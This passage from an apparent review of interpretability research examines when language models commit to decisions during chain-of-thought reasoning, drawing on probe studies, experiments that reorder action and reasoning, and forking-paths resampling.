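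Inserting a sentence into the chain of thought, such as "Correction: the well is worth 8," would be easier, but it might make the model compare the routes again and so reopen a choice it had already made. The experiment with mistaken reasoning has the same limitation, and it also replaced the whole chain of thought instead of changing one fact at one point.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

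In some tasks, the decision is barely readable until the model has reasoned. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B part of a group conversation and asked whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. Speaking was right in about 13% of cases, such as when the group had accepted a false claim.

Before the model began reasoning, a probe on its hidden state predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier given only the conversation reached 0.631, so the hidden state added little or nothing. The probe's AUC stayed near the text classifier's for most of the chain of thought, then rose sharply at the end, reaching 0.976 after the reasoning.

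A comparison with a second version of the model makes the low early score more convincing. Mendi and Bent had trained this version to decide without reasoning, and a probe at the same point in its prompt had an AUC of 0.997, so the method can find an early decision when there is one. The reasoning model's early hidden state did contain information about what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, and this information faded as the decision became readable.

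The high score at the end tells us less about timing, because the model has usually written its conclusion by then and the probe may be detecting that text. Mendi and Bent therefore also tested whether the reasoning affects the decision. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Disrupting the format was evidently enough to push the model towards what it does without reasoning, which is to speak almost every time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, and this effect was modest but statistically reliable.

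*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid with walls. The agent runs on the open model GPT-OSS-20B and reasons before every move. A probe predicted its next move with 41.5% accuracy before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Guessing among four directions would give 25%.

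Sequences of five or more moves, however, were easier to read before the reasoning than after it, although accuracy was low (7.3% for five moves in a row, compared with about 0.1% for guessing). The hidden state also held a rough map of the grid, and the accuracy of a probe for this map fell from 75% to 60% during the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid to the immediate move.

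These percentages don't measure how committed the agent is to a move. Once it has finished reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the probe is still wrong a third of the time. The early accuracy of 41.5% could come from information about the map, since knowing roughly where the agent and the goal are is often enough to guess the next step. Editing the hidden state at a single layer, in the places where the probes had worked, didn't change the agent's moves, so there is no causal evidence that the agent uses the information these probes detect.

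The study also included grids with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. These grids would be a good place to look for a representation of the unchosen route, since both routes are known in advance and equally good. However, the study trained its plan probes only on the moves the agent went on to make.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks which answer a model favours after each step of its reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B usually began without a clear guess. It then often went straight to its final answer, but sometimes favoured other answers first. After a certain step, called the commitment boundary, it almost never favoured a different answer, and the remaining steps seemed not to influence its final answer.

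If this is right, an option that the model mentions after the boundary is usually no longer open. Even before the boundary, a series of different guesses doesn't show that the model held two answers at once. It might have tried one, dropped it and moved to the next, as the Sokoban network may do with some of its routes.

### Putting the action before the reasoning

A more direct way to test whether an action depends on written reasoning is to make the model act before it writes any. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with models that take in camera images and usually write their reasoning before they output a driving or robot command.

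The researchers first kept that order and replaced the reasoning with text that didn't match the scene. The model's F1 score for navigation commands such as turns fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. When they kept the model's own description of the scene and randomly inverted only the direction words, the score fell to 16.80%. So the model mostly follows the direction named in its reasoning, even when the camera image contradicts it. The effect was much smaller when the model had to draw a path to a target, and the average error rose from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

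For navigation commands, changing the reasoning text changes the action, so the action isn't fixed before the reasoning. But if the final step mostly copies a direction from the text, the model may have chosen when it wrote the word "left", or earlier. The experiment doesn't show whether the model compared left with right before writing that word.

Lin and colleagues then trained a model to give the command first and explain it afterwards. It scored 74.50%, compared with 73.49% for a model that didn't reason. On a robot manipulation benchmark, the success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the action first. The two orders require different training, so Lin and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a clean causal test. A model trained on an equal mixture of both orders partly addresses this, because its weights are the same either way. It scored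 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first.

When the action comes before the explanation, the choice has already been made, however carefully the text weighs the options. The model may have compared options in its hidden state before acting, but the explanation can't establish that. Reasoning written before the action can look very similar, so a reader who sees only the list of options can't tell whether the model could still have chosen any of them.

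### A probe may be reading the next word

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) raises a problem for probes applied during the reasoning. Just before a model writes "route B", its hidden state has to contain the information needed to write "B". A probe that finds B there may be detecting the next word rather than the model's decision.

They tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They looked at places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time and hadn't yet named the right one, and included only puzzles that the model went on to solve. At each place they trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the final answer:

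| Model | Next candidate | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe beats guessing by 73.2 percentage points and the second by only 3.5. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before, 85.7% one token before and 38.9% two tokens after it.

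A weak probe could also produce low scores for the final answer, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B to 31.7%. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of that form, though the model might encode its answer differently.

Han and colleagues also swapped hidden states within a single chain of thought. When they replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's, the model wrote the other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. They treat this experiment as exploratory, but it suggests that a model can mention a different option while reasoning with almost no effect on what it chooses.

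Han and colleagues themselves found a counterexample to the objection. They let Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice exam questions and used a probe that could draw on all the hidden states up to a given point. Where the next letter to appear differed from the final answer, the final answer was much easier to read from the hidden states. Across 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the next letter. The final answer was 40.2 points above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was detecting the model's answer and not just the correct one.

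It isn't clear why the two results differ, because the model, the task, the places and the probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes failed to learn the next candidate in the original puzzles. The counterexample shows that a probe can read more than the next word, but not that the model had committed, since a leaning or a predictable answer would look the same.

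The objection applies less to probes that read the hidden state before the reasoning starts, because the model isn't yet about to name its action. It is more serious for high scores at the end of the reasoning, such as Mendi and Bent's 0.976. It also affects any search for unchosen options, because just before a model names an option it will reject, a probe should be able to find that option in the hidden state, whether or not the model could still choose it.

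### Restarting the text at each token

Another way to study alternatives is to see where else the text could have gone. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, look for single tokens that change the outcome. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has three stages:

1. The model writes one response, and the researchers record which other tokens were likely at each position.
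2. At every position, they restart the text with each likely token in turn and let the model write many continuations.
3. They extract the final answer from each continuation and calculate how likely each answer is at each position.

In simplified form, the probability of answer $r$ at position $t$ is

$$o_t(r)=\sum_w p_t(w)\,P(r\mid w),$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the chance that the model writes token $w$ next and $P(r\mid w)$ is the share of continuations from $w$ that end in $r$. Suppose someone asks for the British head of state and the model has written "The current year is". It continues with "2021" 60% of the time, which leads to Queen Elizabeth in 90% of continuations, and with "2024" 40% of the time, which leads to her in 5%. The probability of Queen Elizabeth is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the model has written "2021", it jumps to 0.9.

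A statistical model then searches for positions where the probabilities shift abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found such shifts in many responses. In one response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, when the probability abruptly concentrated on Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Some shifts occurred at unremarkable tokens, such as punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who". Bigelow and colleagues suggest that shifts like these might mean the model settles the outcome as it samples each token, without having planned its answer.

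Resampling shows what the model could output, not what it represented. It would show a clear fork at the junction for the coin-flipping program and none for the look-ahead program, even though only the look-ahead program compares the routes. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have represented both actresses before the 34th token, or it might have written a token at random and continued from there.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) connects forks to hidden states in Llama-3.2-3B. It identifies a direction in the hidden state that reflects how common each word is in general, then weakens that direction. In each of three school mathematics problems, this changed one token and led to a correct solution. In one problem, the model had followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma and then left the birthday host out of its count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and included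 the host.

The better token was already the model's second or third choice, so the edit didn't have to supply it. The model therefore had a score for the alternative token, as the score program has for route B, but it may not have represented the correct solution that followed. To test whether it did, researchers could stop the model just before a fork with two likely outcomes and probe its hidden state for both continuations, controlling for clues in the text.

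These studies don't establish when the frontier models of 2026 commit to an action. Esakkiraja, Cox, Arghal, Han, Mendi and Bent, and their colleagues probed no model larger than about 20 billion parameters. Mendi and Bent also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but only measured when it chose to speak. Outside researchers generally can't read the hidden states of frontier models, but they can change the order of reasoning and action or, if the developer allows it, insert a correction partway through the reasoning.
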